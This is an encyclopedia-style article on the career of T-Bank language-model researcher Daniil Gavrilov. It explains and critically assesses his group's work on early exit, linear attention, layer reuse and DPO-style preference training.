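# Daniil Gavrilov: career and research at T-Bank (formerly Tinkoff)

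## Gavrilov's career and research group, 2019–2026

Daniil Gavrilov is a Russian machine learning researcher who works on language models at T-Bank, a Russian bank called Tinkoff until 2024. He published his first papers while at the social network VK and had moved to the bank by February 2022. In July 2024 the bank presented him as head of Omut AI, a laboratory that its research group, T-Bank AI Research, opened with Central University. His entry in dblp, a public index of computer science papers, listed 23 separate works in February 2026, the earliest from January 2019 and the latest from October 2025. Most of them deal with making language models more efficient, training them on people's preferences, or finding recognisable concepts in the numbers inside them.

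Outside the papers, little about him is public. No reliable source gives his education or the date he joined the bank.

### Some terms

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given the pieces before it, so it can write text one piece at a time. Each of its layers takes in a list of numbers for every piece of text and puts out a new list, the hidden state, which the next layer takes as its input. Balagansky and Gavrilov (2022), in *PALBERT*, write this as hᵢ = S(hᵢ₋₁), where h₀ is the input text turned into numbers, S is the layer and hᵢ is the hidden state after step i. They started from ALBERT, which runs the same layer 12 times and then computes its answer from the last hidden state.

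Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further for a particular task or behaviour. In this group's papers, alignment means training a model so that its answers match human preferences, though the term has wider meanings elsewhere in AI safety. In *Т-Банк оптимизирует процессы дообучения языковых моделей* (2026), the Russian publisher Открытые системы compared one common form of alignment to a teacher showing a pupil two answers to the same question and explaining which is better, instead of praising a good answer on one occasion and criticising a bad one on another.

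NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are the leading conferences in machine learning, and ACL and EMNLP are the leading ones in language processing. Acceptance means that several researchers in the field reviewed a paper and the organisers judged it worth presenting. Reviewers rarely rerun the experiments, so acceptance suggests that the work is interesting and competent but doesn't guarantee that the result holds. Workshops attached to these conferences usually have lower standards for acceptance.

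### Why a bank does this research

T-Bank has many uses for language models. In *AI Technologies*, T-Technologies, the group that owns the bank, describes software that checks the quality of customer service, search over knowledge bases with billions of documents, and dialogue systems that deal with customers' problems. In 2024 the bank also built six AI assistants, for finance, investment, shopping, travel, calls and communication with children. They run on Gen-T, its own set of specialised language models, according to ITMO News in *AI Center at T-Bank*.

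In *Исследователи ИИ-центра «Т-Банка» разработали новые методы обучения моделей для снижения затрат* (2026), the IT news site CNews reported the bank's practical reasons for training models in-house. Security requirements keep some companies from sending corporate data to outside models, and companies that run models on their own machines have to pay for the processors. T-Bank replaced many narrow models with one general model of 32 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. That model now handles requests from more than 200 internal services, for between a quarter and a third of what they would cost on Qwen3-235B, an open Chinese model seven times larger. A second method trains a model to extract data from any type of document, which costs 80% less than doing it by hand.

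None of this requires a bank to publish papers on, say, how a concept changes as it passes through a model's layers. It does so partly because general findings about training also save money. T-Technologies' researchers compared methods of preference training and found that most need only 5–10% of the examples used in the first, supervised stage to reach at least 95% of the full result. As Открытые системы pointed out, a team that knows this can test an idea before it collects and labels a whole dataset. Recruitment is probably another motive, because the bank's university laboratories let it assess students early.

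Reputation also matters to T-Technologies, which writes in *T-Technology Group’s AI Research*, "We set trends and create open technologies". The company has made some of its work open, including T-Decision-1, a family of five models for decision-making released in December 2026, as CNews reported in *Группа «Т-Технологии» представила открытые ИИ-модели нового класса T-Decision-1* (2026).

### From VK to Tinkoff

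The earliest trace of Gavrilov is probably the code for a neural network that generates sequences such as text, which a programmer with the username kefirski last updated in March 2017. Gavrilov uses the same username on the model-sharing site Hugging Face (*Daniil Gavrilov*). The code has 356 stars, bookmarks that other programmers use to show interest, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms (*kefirski/pytorch_RVAE*).

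Gavrilov's first indexed paper is *Self-Attentive Model for Headline Generation*, from January 2019, in which Gavrilov, Kalaidin and Malykh (2019) trained a model to write headlines for news articles. All three gave VK's office on Nevsky Avenue in Saint Petersburg as their address. The second author, Pavel Kalaidin, is a co-author of every work dblp lists for Gavrilov up to 2021. By his own account, Kalaidin was head of applied research at VK, was responsible for ranking the newsfeed, and led the development of speech recognition for voice messages. In October 2019 he founded VK's AI research laboratory at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, which he describes as small and mainly focused on language processing.

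Gavrilov belonged to that laboratory while keeping his job at VK. *Weight Squeezing* (Chumachenko, Gavrilov and colleagues, 2020), a paper on shrinking models, lists his affiliations as VK, the VK laboratory and the Moscow institute. The institute hosted the laboratory, so that affiliation is no evidence that he studied there.

Kalaidin left for Tinkoff before Gavrilov did, joining in November 2020 as director of AI, in charge of the bank's AI strategy and its centre for AI technologies. *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin, 2021), posted in January 2021, lists Kalaidin at Tinkoff, with a note that he had done the work while at VK. It still gives Gavrilov a VK address and the same three affiliations as before.

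*FastRPB* (Zubkov and Gavrilov, 2022), posted in February 2022, is the earliest of Gavrilov's indexed papers to list Tinkoff as his affiliation. He and Zubkov began the project at the end of 2020 and finished it in the autumn of 2021, so he may well have changed employers partway through. The papers show only that he moved between January 2021 and February 2022.

Nikita Balagansky also moved from VK to Tinkoff. He was at the VK laboratory and the Moscow institute when he worked with Gavrilov on shrinking models, and both men were at Tinkoff by April 2022, when they posted *PALBERT*. Judging by the dates, they seem to have followed Kalaidin to the bank, but their affiliations don't show who recruited whom. Kalaidin has since left and now heads AI at Sumsub, a verification company.

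### T-Bank AI Research and its names

The research group seems to have formed at about the time Gavrilov arrived. When T-Bank (2024) announced Omut AI in July 2024, it said the group was three years old, which would mean it started around mid-2021. T-Bank also said the group had more than 20 papers at large international conferences and workshops, and had been cited by scientists at Berkeley, Stanford and Google DeepMind. This record belongs to the whole group, which worked on computer vision and recommender systems as well as language.

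The distinction matters for T-Bank's claim that an algorithm for training and adapting AI, presented at NeurIPS in 2023, was the most efficient of its kind in the world. Gavrilov has no NeurIPS 2023 paper in dblp. His two works from that year are preprints, which authors post without conference review, and the credit for the algorithm appears to belong to colleagues. His NeurIPS paper in the index is *PALBERT*, from 2022.

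The group appears under several names: Tinkoff in papers up to 2024, T-Bank AI Research in the July 2024 announcement, and usually T-Tech in affiliations from late 2024. T-Technologies now divides its research among teams. The Foundational AI Research team covers the subjects of Gavrilov's papers: language models, their interpretability and alignment, better architectures, and reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding some of its outputs over others). The other teams work on recommender systems, on algorithms and distributed computing, and on AI for software engineering.

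Gavrilov's exact post in late 2026 is uncertain, because the latest firm public record of his title is the July 2024 announcement. His Hugging Face profile includes papers from February and March 2026, so he was still publishing then. The profile also shows him as a member of the T-Bank-AI and T-Tech organisations, but profile pages go out of date, and membership is weak evidence of employment and weaker evidence of his exact post.

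### Omut AI and Gavrilov's public views

Omut is a Russian word for a deep pool in a river, which T-Bank explained as a metaphor for "deep" learning. The partner, Central University, is a new institution backed by T-Bank, VK and other large Russian companies. It received its permanent licence in July 2023. T-Bank's researchers already supervised a laboratory at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology. Omut extended the arrangement to Central University's students, who could join the bank's research group after a successful internship. The researchers also agreed to help create and teach the university's AI courses.

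The laboratory began with three lines of research. The first, AI alignment, combines language processing with reinforcement learning, with the stated aim of making AI behave predictably, stay under human control and fit human needs and values. The second, LLM Foundations, covers more efficient architectures for large language models (LLMs) and ways to improve their reasoning. The third, multimodal AI, concerns models that interact with people through text, sound and vision. T-Bank promised open research, with results available to the whole scientific and industrial community.

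As head of the laboratory, Gavrilov gave a statement for the announcement that is the main public source for his views. He said that what seemed like magic a few years earlier had become reality, and that AI had brought humanity to the threshold of a great many scientific, engineering and social discoveries. He also said that existing systems had limits, and named some questions that the largest laboratories had yet to answer: how to use models safely, how to make them adapt to arbitrary tasks, and how to make interaction between people and AI seamless.

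Safety comes first in that list, but he didn't say which dangers he had in mind or how serious he thought they were. The description of the alignment line goes further and mentions AI slipping out of human control, but that is the bank's description of a programme. Neither text is enough to establish his personal position on catastrophic risk.

Gavrilov was more definite about Russia, arguing that it needs its own research into the fundamental questions of AI, both to set global technology trends and to build advanced domestic systems for its own needs. Evgeny Ivashkevich, the university's rector, went further and spoke of students helping to create a Russian "sovereign AI", a phrase Gavrilov did not use.

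A national case for research conflicts somewhat with a promise to publish everything, since rivals can read the papers too. The two are compatible if the aim is influence and a supply of trained people, which is roughly what "setting trends" suggests. In practice, the group's independence is only partial. For example, the T-Technologies comparison of preference-training methods used Llama, Mistral and Qwen, all foreign models, according to Открытые системы. The researchers contributed knowledge of how to train such models.

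No longer interview or talk that would fill out these views appears to be on public record.

### Collaborators and the order of names

Balagansky co-authored 16 of the 23 works that dblp lists for Gavrilov, from the 2022 papers on more efficient models to most of the interpretability work of 2024 and 2025. The actual number is higher, because dblp indexes the first version of *Weight Squeezing*, which did not yet list him as an author.

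The other regular co-authors appear from 2024. Yaroslav Aksenov was first author of the group's ACL paper that year on a model architecture that needs less compute, and then joined Balagansky in the work on sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state into a small number of interpretable features. Daniil Laptev works in the same area and led the group's ICML 2025 paper on following features from layer to layer. Boris Shaposhnikov and Alexey Gorbatovski work mainly on training from preferences, including the Trust Region methods, which update the reference model used in training. They seem to work as a pair, since each has six works with Gavrilov and the other is a co-author on all of them. Viacheslav Sinii works with Gavrilov mainly on reasoning and how small additions to a model's hidden states can improve it.

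These lines of research overlap a good deal. All six men co-wrote *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), which uses interpretability tools to study what reinforcement learning changes inside a model.

Gavrilov is usually listed as the last author, as he is on 12 of the 14 works that dblp dates to 2024 and 2025. By convention, the last author of a machine learning paper is the senior researcher, often the person who runs the group or supervised the project. That fits his role at Omut AI, but it does not show who had the idea or how much of the daily work he did. He has also been first author, most recently on *Ahead-of-Time P-Tuning* (2023), a preprint with Balagansky.

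Author order sometimes means very little. Gavrilov was listed first and Balagansky second when *PALBERT* appeared at an ACL workshop in 2022, but their order was reversed at NeurIPS later that year. Artem Chumachenko and Gavrilov declared equal contributions to *Weight Squeezing*, and according to a footnote in the paper, a Fortnite match decided whose name went first.

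## Early research on text generation and cheaper language models, 2019–2024

Most of Gavrilov's papers before 2024 address one of two practical problems, improving the text a model writes or reducing the computing resources it needs. The experiments used models with fewer than a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, though some of the ideas lasted longer.

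Nearly all of these models are transformers, as are most current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words), and each layer uses a mechanism called attention to pass information between tokens.

### Three papers from the VK years

Earlier headline generators often worked from an article's first sentence or a ready-made summary. Gavrilov and colleagues instead trained a transformer on the article's full text. On New York Times articles it scored 24.84 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with the real headline, against 21.23 for a model given only the first sentence. Five annotators compared headlines for 100 articles and preferred the journalist's in 57.4% of cases and the model's in 15.2%. The researchers called this close to human parity, which is true only if ties count in the model's favour. They also drew the 100 articles from the training data. None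 of Gavrilov's later indexed papers is about headline generation.

Chumachenko and colleagues wanted text classifiers small enough for a phone app. They computed each weight matrix Θˢ of the small model from the matching matrix Θᵗ of a larger, already trained model, using Θˢ = LΘᵗR, where training adjusts L and R. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, a model with 1.1 million parameters scored 71.5% with this method and 65.0% without it. The large model, with 41 million parameters, scored 81.3%. The small model's gain shrank to 0.3 points when they halved the size of its hidden state. dblp lists the work only as a preprint, and T-Bank later took the opposite approach, switching to one large general model.

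The third problem was that language models of the time tended to repeat themselves. An existing remedy, unlikelihood training, lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared. Lagutin and colleagues added a reward to this method. The model writes a continuation and receives a reward equal to one minus the share of repeated four-token sequences. Training then makes continuations with above-average rewards more likely. When a small GPT-2 (an OpenAI model from 2019) always chose the most likely next token, repetition fell from 5.6% with unlikelihood training alone to between 0.5% and 0.9% with the reward added. When it picked at random from a wide range of likely tokens, the advantage almost disappeared. They planned to reward low toxicity and low bias next. Rewards became a main subject for the group only from 2024, when the aim was to match human preferences.

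### Early exit and PALBERT

A transformer normally runs all its layers on every input, even an easy one. Early exit means stopping at an intermediate layer and answering from that layer's hidden state. This saves time and can improve accuracy, because extra layers sometimes turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

Deciding when to stop is the hard part. Some methods stop once the model's confidence is high enough, but ALBERT's confidence can keep rising through all 12 steps even on tasks where it is more accurate after 10. PABEE, a method from 2020, puts a classifier on each layer and stops when the predictions from several layers in a row agree.

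Banino, Balaguer and Blundell proposed learning when to stop, in *PonderNet* (2021). After each layer, a small extra network reads the hidden state and outputs λᵢ, the probability of stopping at layer i if the model has got that far. The overall probability of stopping at layer i is therefore

p(i) = λᵢ × (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)…(1 − λᵢ₋₁).

Training maximises Σ p(i) log p(y | x, i) − β·KL. The first term is higher when the model gives the correct answer y to input x a high probability, averaged over the layers where it might stop. The KL term measures how far the stopping probabilities differ from a pattern chosen in advance, and β sets the weight of this penalty. The trained model stops at random, with probability λᵢ at each layer it reaches, so the same sentence can get different answers on different runs.

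Balagansky and Gavrilov replaced the random draws with Q-exit, a fixed rule that adds up p(i) layer by layer and stops when the total passes a threshold. If the first three layers give stopping probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, the total is 0.1 after layer one, 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37 after layer two, and 0.37 + 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.685 after layer three. With a threshold of 0.5, the model always stops at layer three. With random draws, it would stop there in 31.5% of runs and earlier in 37%. Stopping at the single most probable layer would save no computation, because finding that layer requires running all of them.

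They also fed the small network the previous hidden state along with the current one, so that the decision could depend on how the state was changing.

The main test was GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. These are the test scores for the average and for three of the eight tasks:

| | ALBERT, all layers | PABEE | PonderNet | PALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight tasks | 80.3 | 79.3 | 77.2 | 80.6 |
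| RTE (does one text follow from another?) | 70.0 | 71.1 | 68.6 | 73.5 |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 50.5 | 46.0 | 43.7 | 48.6 |
| MNLI (like RTE, with far more data) | 79.0 | 79.2 | 81.1 | 79.8 |

PALBERT matched or beat PABEE on all eight tasks. It scored lower than PonderNet on MNLI, although the paper prints PALBERT's score in bold as the best. The lower score may be a fluke or a misprint, since PALBERT was three points ahead on the MNLI development data. PALBERT scored lower than ALBERT with all its layers on five of the eight tasks, and its average would also have been lower without RTE. The result is therefore best read as a reduction in computation with little or no loss of accuracy. Results were weaker with RoBERTa, another pre-trained model. The new method averaged 82.1 to PABEE's 81.3, but PABEE scored higher on five of the eight tasks, and the full model scored 83.2.

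Most of the improvement over PonderNet came from the stopping rule, Q-exit. On RTE's development data, Q-exit alone raised the score from 73.5 to 77.3, and adding all the other changes raised it only to 77.8.

Balagansky and Gavrilov chose a threshold of 0.5 because it worked best, without a theoretical reason for it. They also found that results depended heavily on the stopping pattern chosen in advance, so the method needs more tuning than PABEE. *PonderNet* had reported that its method was robust to this choice, but it tested different problems, such as parity (whether a count is odd or even), and the robustness evidently didn't carry over to fine-tuning ALBERT.

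Researchers are still working on models that learn when to stop computing. In *Learning to Ponder* (2025), a controller decides how many times to adjust a model's hidden state before the model answers, and *AdaPonderLM* (2026) varies the amount of computation token by token. Both address the same problem as PALBERT, but that alone doesn't show that PALBERT influenced them.

### Controlling text, and two preprints from 2023

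In 2022 the group also posted two preprints on controlling what a model writes. In *Classifiers are Better Experts for Controllable Text Generation*, Sitdikov, Balagansky and colleagues (2022) guided GPT-2 with an ordinary text classifier, a type of model with thousands of free versions available to download. For each of the 100 most likely next tokens, the classifier estimates p(toxic), the probability that the text would be toxic with that token added. The method then multiplies the token's probability by p(toxic)^α, so a negative α favours harmless text. Over 10,000 non-toxic prompts with 25 continuations each, the chance of getting at least one toxic continuation fell from 43.1% to 3.3%, compared with 6.4% for DExperts, the best competing method. On the most toxic prompts, DExperts still produced less toxicity, but its text was less natural. The method is slow for long passages because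 the classifier must process the whole text again at every step. Strong guidance can also distort the meaning. With α at −10, GPT-2 continued "Her death was first" with "celebrated widely". The group's work from 2024 mostly changes the model itself.

In *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2022), Rofin, Balagansky and Gavrilov fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on positive film reviews and another on negative ones, then averaged their weights as θ = αθ⁺ + (1 − α)θ⁻. Although a model's output depends on its weights in a very complicated way, every mixture produced normal text, which became steadily more positive as α rose, even somewhat past 1. They argue that fine-tuning moves the weights only slightly, and that the model behaves almost linearly over small distances. Consistent with this, averaging two models that had been pre-trained separately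 failed completely. *Continuous Language Model Interpolation for Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation* (2024) applied the same kind of mixing to several attributes at once, and Gavrilov's group later used weight averaging to update the reference policy in preference training.

Gavrilov co-wrote two more preprints in 2023. In *Ahead-of-Time P-Tuning*, Gavrilov and Balagansky (2023) adapted one model to many tasks by adding a learned vector for each token before every layer, with almost no loss of speed. In *Diffusion Language Models Generation Can Be Halted Early*, Lo Cicero Vaina, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2023) cut the generation time of diffusion models by 10–40% without lowering quality.

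Diffusion language models refine a whole passage over many steps instead of writing it token by token. In 2023 they lagged behind ordinary models. According to *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026), a commercial one, Mercury, now produces more than 1,000 tokens a second, and Google and NVIDIA have released open ones. Stopping the refinement early still helps. In *Just on Time* (2026), Kohut, Shykula and colleagues fix each token separately as soon as it settles.

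### Linear attention and ReBased

Attention gives each token three lists of numbers: a query q, a key k and a value v. The output for token i is a weighted average of the values of the tokens up to that point,

yᵢ = Σⱼ sim(qᵢ, kⱼ)vⱼ / Σⱼ sim(qᵢ, kⱼ), with sim(q, k) = exp(q·k/√d),

where d is the length of the lists. Every query has to meet every earlier key, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons.

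In 2020, Katharopoulos and colleagues avoided this by replacing the exponential with a product φ(q)·φ(k), where the kernel function φ transforms queries and keys separately. The numerator becomes φ(qᵢ)·Σⱼ φ(kⱼ)vⱼ, and the sum no longer involves the query. The model can keep it as a running total and update it once per token, so computation grows only in proportion to the text's length. However, this fixed-size total has to hold everything the model may need from the text, and models of this kind did worse than ordinary transformers.

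The choice of φ matters a lot. For their Based model (2024), Arora and colleagues used the first terms of the exponential's Taylor series, sim(q, k) = 1 + q·k + (q·k)²/2. In *Linear Transformers with Learnable Kernel Functions are Better In-Context Models*, Aksenov, Balagansky and colleagues (2024) pointed out that this expression never falls below 0.5, its value when q·k = −1. Making q·k more negative than that raises the similarity again. Based therefore can't ignore a token. In a text with 2,000 irrelevant tokens, their combined weight is at least 1,000, so the one relevant token needs a similarity of at least 1,000 to supply half the output.

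Their replacement, ReBased, uses

φ(x) = (γ·norm(x) + β)²,

where norm rescales the numbers to a standard range, and γ and β are learned separately for queries and keys. A square can be exactly zero, and training decides where that zero falls. The change added fewer than 7,000 parameters to a model of 147.5 million.

In the recall test, a model reads a sequence of paired items and must later supply the partners of several of them. Averaged over four very small models, ReBased scored 61% and Based 51% at a length of 2,048 tokens. At 256 tokens, the averages were 63% and 58%. Both scored 99% at the largest of the four sizes, so the new kernel helps mainly when memory is limited. A plain square, φ(x) = x², did worse than Based, scoring 44% on the long sequences. Adding only the rescaling raised this to 58%, so the learned parameters in the paper's title account for a fairly small part of the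 gain.

Ordinary attention remained well ahead. In one check, the overlap between the positions a model weighted and those it needed was 0.999 for attention, 0.173 for ReBased and 0.157 for Based. Attention also led in language modelling on the Pile, a large text collection. Its perplexity (how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better) was 11.98, compared with 12.90 for ReBased and 12.99 for Based, so ReBased closed about a tenth of the gap between Based and attention. The attention model had about 3% more parameters. On tokens that had already occurred in the text, where recall should matter most, perplexity was 3.07 for attention, 3.25 for ReBased and 3.27 for Based.

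Aksenov and colleagues acknowledged these limits and said they had not tested large models. *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) cites more recent studies in which linear attention performs comparably to ordinary attention. Aksenov's team found a real flaw in a leading design, and ReBased fixed it with little extra computation, but their results don't suggest that this flaw was the main limit on linear attention's performance.

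### Reusing earlier layers

In a standard transformer, each layer's attention uses only the hidden states from the previous layer, so information from layer two reaches layer twelve only if every layer in between preserves it. The group's later paper, *You Do Not Fully Utilize Transformer's Representation Capacity* (Gerasimov, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025), introduces Layer-Integrated Memory (LIMe), which lets each layer's attention use a learned mixture of the keys and values from all earlier layers. LIMe needs almost no extra memory because transformers already store those keys and values.

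In models of about a billion parameters, LIMe lowered perplexity by 1.15% and reached the same training loss with roughly 15% less computation. With grouped-query attention, a common memory-saving variant, the reductions were 0.91% and 8.9%. Gains were much larger on artificial tasks. Four-layer models solved 71.6% of arithmetic problems with six numbers when they used LIMe, compared with 41.3% without it. A 64-layer model with LIMe also outperformed a 128-layer model without it.

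Mixing all 128 layers slowed each training step by 15%. Using only the first seven and the current one cut the slowdown to 2.3% and slightly improved perplexity, which suggests that the early layers contain most of the information later ones lack. Gains on ordinary benchmarks were modest. In a comparison at 360 million parameters, LIMe raised the average score over nine tasks from 44.19 to 45.09.

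Gerasimov and colleagues attribute the gains to less "representation collapse", in which different tokens become hard to tell apart in deeper layers. Their measurements support this for the values that attention uses, but the evidence for the hidden states is mixed, so they limit their claim. The problem is still open, and *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) addresses a similar collapse in the middle layers by making some layers wider than others.

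## Training models on preferences and rewards, 2024–2026

In 2024 the group proposed a change to DPO and similar preference-training methods and reported large gains from it. A year later, several of the same researchers compared eight such methods and found that careful tuning removed many of the differences between them, which casts doubt on part of the 2024 result.

### How DPO works, and how it goes wrong

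Preference training uses prompts that each have two answers, one preferred and one rejected. The older approach first trains a reward model to score answers, then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers that score highly. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023 to avoid the need for a reward model.

DPO uses two copies of a language model that has already learned to follow instructions. Training changes one copy, the policy π, and leaves the other, the reference policy π_ref, as it was. For a prompt x with preferred answer y⁺ and rejected answer y⁻, the loss is

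L = −log σ(m), where m = β[log(π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x))].

The function σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start the two copies are identical, so m is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.22 with β = 1 but only to 0.63 with β = 0.1. A small β therefore lets the policy move far from the reference before the loss levels off.

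The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers. If the probability of the preferred answer drops from 1% to 0.5% and that of the rejected one from 1% to 0.1%, the loss improves, although the preferred answer is now half as likely. The missing 1.4 percentage points go to other answers, which nobody has rated. This is a practical problem because DPO typically works by making rejected answers less likely rather than preferred ones more likely, according to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual for a widely available training tool.

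Overoptimization means that quality falls as the policy drifts too far from the reference model. Researchers first studied it with reward models, whose mistakes a policy can learn to exploit. DPO shows a similar pattern without a reward model, and one proposed explanation is that it shifts probability towards unrated answers.

A related method, IPO (Identity Preference Optimization), uses the same difference of log ratios without the β in front. It penalises the squared distance between that difference and a target of 1/(2β), so there is no benefit in going past the target. Another, KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization), scores each answer separately against a baseline. It can give losses more weight than gains, because the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that a loss matters more to people than an equal gain.

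### Moving the reference policy

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, proposed updating the reference during training. The paper appeared at ICLR 2025, with Gavrilov as last author. It gives two ways to do this, where θ stands for the policy's weights and θ_ref for the reference's:

- The soft update mixes the policy into the reference after every training step, θ_ref ← αθ + (1 − α)θ_ref.
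- The hard update copies the policy into the reference, θ_ref ← θ, once every τ steps.

With α = 0, the reference stays fixed and the method is ordinary DPO. With α = 0.6, only 6.4% of the original reference remains after three steps, so the reference follows the policy very closely. Mixing is possible because both copies start from the same weights, the condition under which weight averaging had worked in the group's earlier research. The researchers named the approach Trust Region alignment, after optimisation methods that search only within a limited range at each step. They applied it to all three methods as TR-DPO, TR-IPO and TR-KTO.

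Their argument for it concerns curvature, or how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights change. Let s = −m, which starts at 0 and usually becomes negative as the policy learns. The curvature of the DPO loss is the average over the training pairs of

σ(s)∇²s + σ(s)(1 − σ(s))∇s∇sᵀ,

where ∇s and ∇²s are the first and second derivatives of s with respect to the weights. When s goes from 0 to −4, the factor σ(s) falls from 0.5 to 0.018, and σ(s)(1 − σ(s)) falls from 0.25 to about 0.018. The loss surface becomes nearly flat. Gorbatovski and colleagues hypothesised that if the preferred answers have started to lose probability by then, training can't easily reverse the decline. A hard update makes the two copies identical again, which returns s to 0 and restores the curvature.

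This is plausible, but a simpler explanation also fits the formulas. The factor σ(s) multiplies the slope of the DPO loss as well as its curvature, so each update also restores the strength of the training signal, which could account for some of the benefit. The curvature argument is also weaker for IPO, where part of the curvature doesn't shrink as training approaches the target, and for KTO, where the researchers relied on experiments because the derivation was too difficult.

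The researchers first tested the idea on a tiny network that chooses among nine possible sequences of actions. They trained it on three of the sequences, then on a single preference between two of those three, and repeated this 100 times with different random seeds. Plain DPO and IPO moved some probability to sequences outside the pair, while their Trust Region versions made the preferred sequence more likely and the outside sequences less likely. Plain KTO showed no overoptimization in this test, so the test gives no reason to expect TR-KTO to improve on it.

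### Results on real language models

The main summarization test used Reddit posts and Pythia, a family of open models. GPT-4 compared summaries from each Trust Region method with those from the corresponding plain method on 500 posts. For the model with 6.9 billion parameters, the paper reports win-rate improvements of 8.4% over DPO, 14.3% over IPO and 15% over KTO, calculated as wins minus losses. TR-DPO, for example, won 49.4% of comparisons, lost 41.0% and tied the rest.

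They are also the results of the hard update at one model size. The same subtraction for every size gives a more mixed picture (in percentage points, with α = 0.6 and τ = 512):

| | 2.8B, soft | 2.8B, hard | 6.9B, soft | 6.9B, hard | 12B, soft | 12B, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TR-DPO | +4.6 | +5.4 | −7.8 | +8.4 | −1.2 | −3.6 |
| TR-IPO | −2.2 | +1.2 | −9.0 | +14.3 | −9.0 | +9.2 |
| TR-KTO | +4.0 | +6.4 | +6.8 | +15.0 | +0.2 | +16.6 |

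With 500 comparisons, the margin of error on such a difference is about eight points either way, so the gain for DPO at 6.9 billion parameters is barely distinguishable from chance. At 12 billion, both kinds of update did slightly worse than plain DPO. The hard update's gains for IPO and KTO are more convincing because they are large at both larger sizes.

To test the updates on general questions, the researchers trained Meta's open model Llama 3 8B and scored it on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed competitor. The length-controlled score corrects for GPT-4's preference for long answers. The better of the two updates raised this score from 18.2 to 27.7 for DPO, from 14.4 to 29.5 for IPO and from 14.2 to 16.5 for KTO. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, the best gains were much smaller for DPO (5.4 points) and IPO (3.3), and about the same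 for KTO (2.4). When training started from the Instruct version of Llama 3, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions, the AlpacaEval gains were 3.2 points for DPO, 8.0 for IPO and 8.2 for KTO.

The AlpacaEval comparison has an important weakness. The group tried many values of α and τ for its own methods on the benchmark, but took the scores for plain DPO, IPO and KTO from a paper by other researchers, whose set-up it copied. Better tuning of the plain methods might have closed some of the gap.

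The evidence on overoptimization is better in this respect, because the researchers varied β for both the plain and the Trust Region methods. They trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on conversations and had GPT-4 rate its answers to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as coherence, helpfulness and harmlessness. The two kinds of method scored about the same at small distances from the original model, but at larger distances the plain methods got worse and the Trust Region versions reached a higher peak. At equal distance, TR-DPO also left both the preferred and the rejected answers more probable than DPO did. Gorbatovski and colleagues concluded that keeping probability from shifting to unrated answers matters more than making rejected answers as improbable as possible.

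In ordinary DPO, the reference keeps the policy close to a model whose behaviour people already know. A moving reference loosens this constraint, because the policy can move much further from the original model in small steps. The researchers accept this if quality improves, which is reasonable only to the extent that the measure of quality is reliable. GPT-4 models judged all the comparisons described here, and the researchers raise the question of whether these models are suitable judges.

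The methods add only 2.9% to 7.4% to training time, but their results depend heavily on the settings. In the conversation test, TR-KTO beat KTO by 40.4% to 33.6% when it copied the policy every 512 steps. It lost by 79.0% to 11.8% when it copied the policy every 1,024 steps, and by 88.0% to 2.6% when it did so every 64 steps. On Llama 3, training became unstable with α = 0.9 or with τ below 16. The paper calls this sensitivity an opportunity for tuning, but it is a drawback for anyone with a limited budget, especially as the best τ was 512 for Pythia and around 32 to 64 for Llama.

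### Use in training libraries

TRL, Hugging Face's library for training language models, includes an option to update the reference during DPO. An earlier version of the *TRL documentation* credits the idea to the TR-DPO paper. TRL combines the two updates by mixing the policy into the reference, with a chosen weight, at a set interval of training steps. The option is still in the 2026 documentation, but it doesn't work with the common practice of calculating the reference's probabilities once before training to save computation.

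EasyDeL, another training library, has settings with the same names as TRL's, switched off by default. The Swift library added reference updates for GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, in May 2025, according to its *GRPO* documentation, so the idea has spread beyond preference pairs. This is good evidence that developers found the idea worth including, but it isn't an independent test of whether the method works.

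### Comparing the methods fairly

By 2025, DPO had many variants, most with a paper reporting that it outperformed the others. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) asked which of the variants' design choices matter in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. The paper began as a preprint and a workshop paper, and a revised version appeared at ICML 2026. Gavrilov is again the last author.

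Six of the eight methods teach the model to follow instructions before preference training, while ORPO and ASFT do both at once. The methods also score answers differently. DPO uses the log ratio log(π/π_ref), while ORPO and ASFT use the log odds, log(π/(1 − π)), which need no reference policy.

The researchers paid most attention to how the scores enter the loss, which earlier comparisons had largely ignored. Pairwise methods, including DPO and IPO, look only at the difference between the scores of the two answers. Pointwise methods push the preferred answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down separately. ASFT is the simplest example. Because σ(log(π/(1 − π))) is just π, its preference loss reduces to

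−log π(y⁺|x) − log(1 − π(y⁻|x)),

which is the usual loss for sorting answers into good and bad one at a time. The first term is also exactly the loss used in supervised training, so adding a supervised loss on top, as the original ASFT does, counts the same thing twice.

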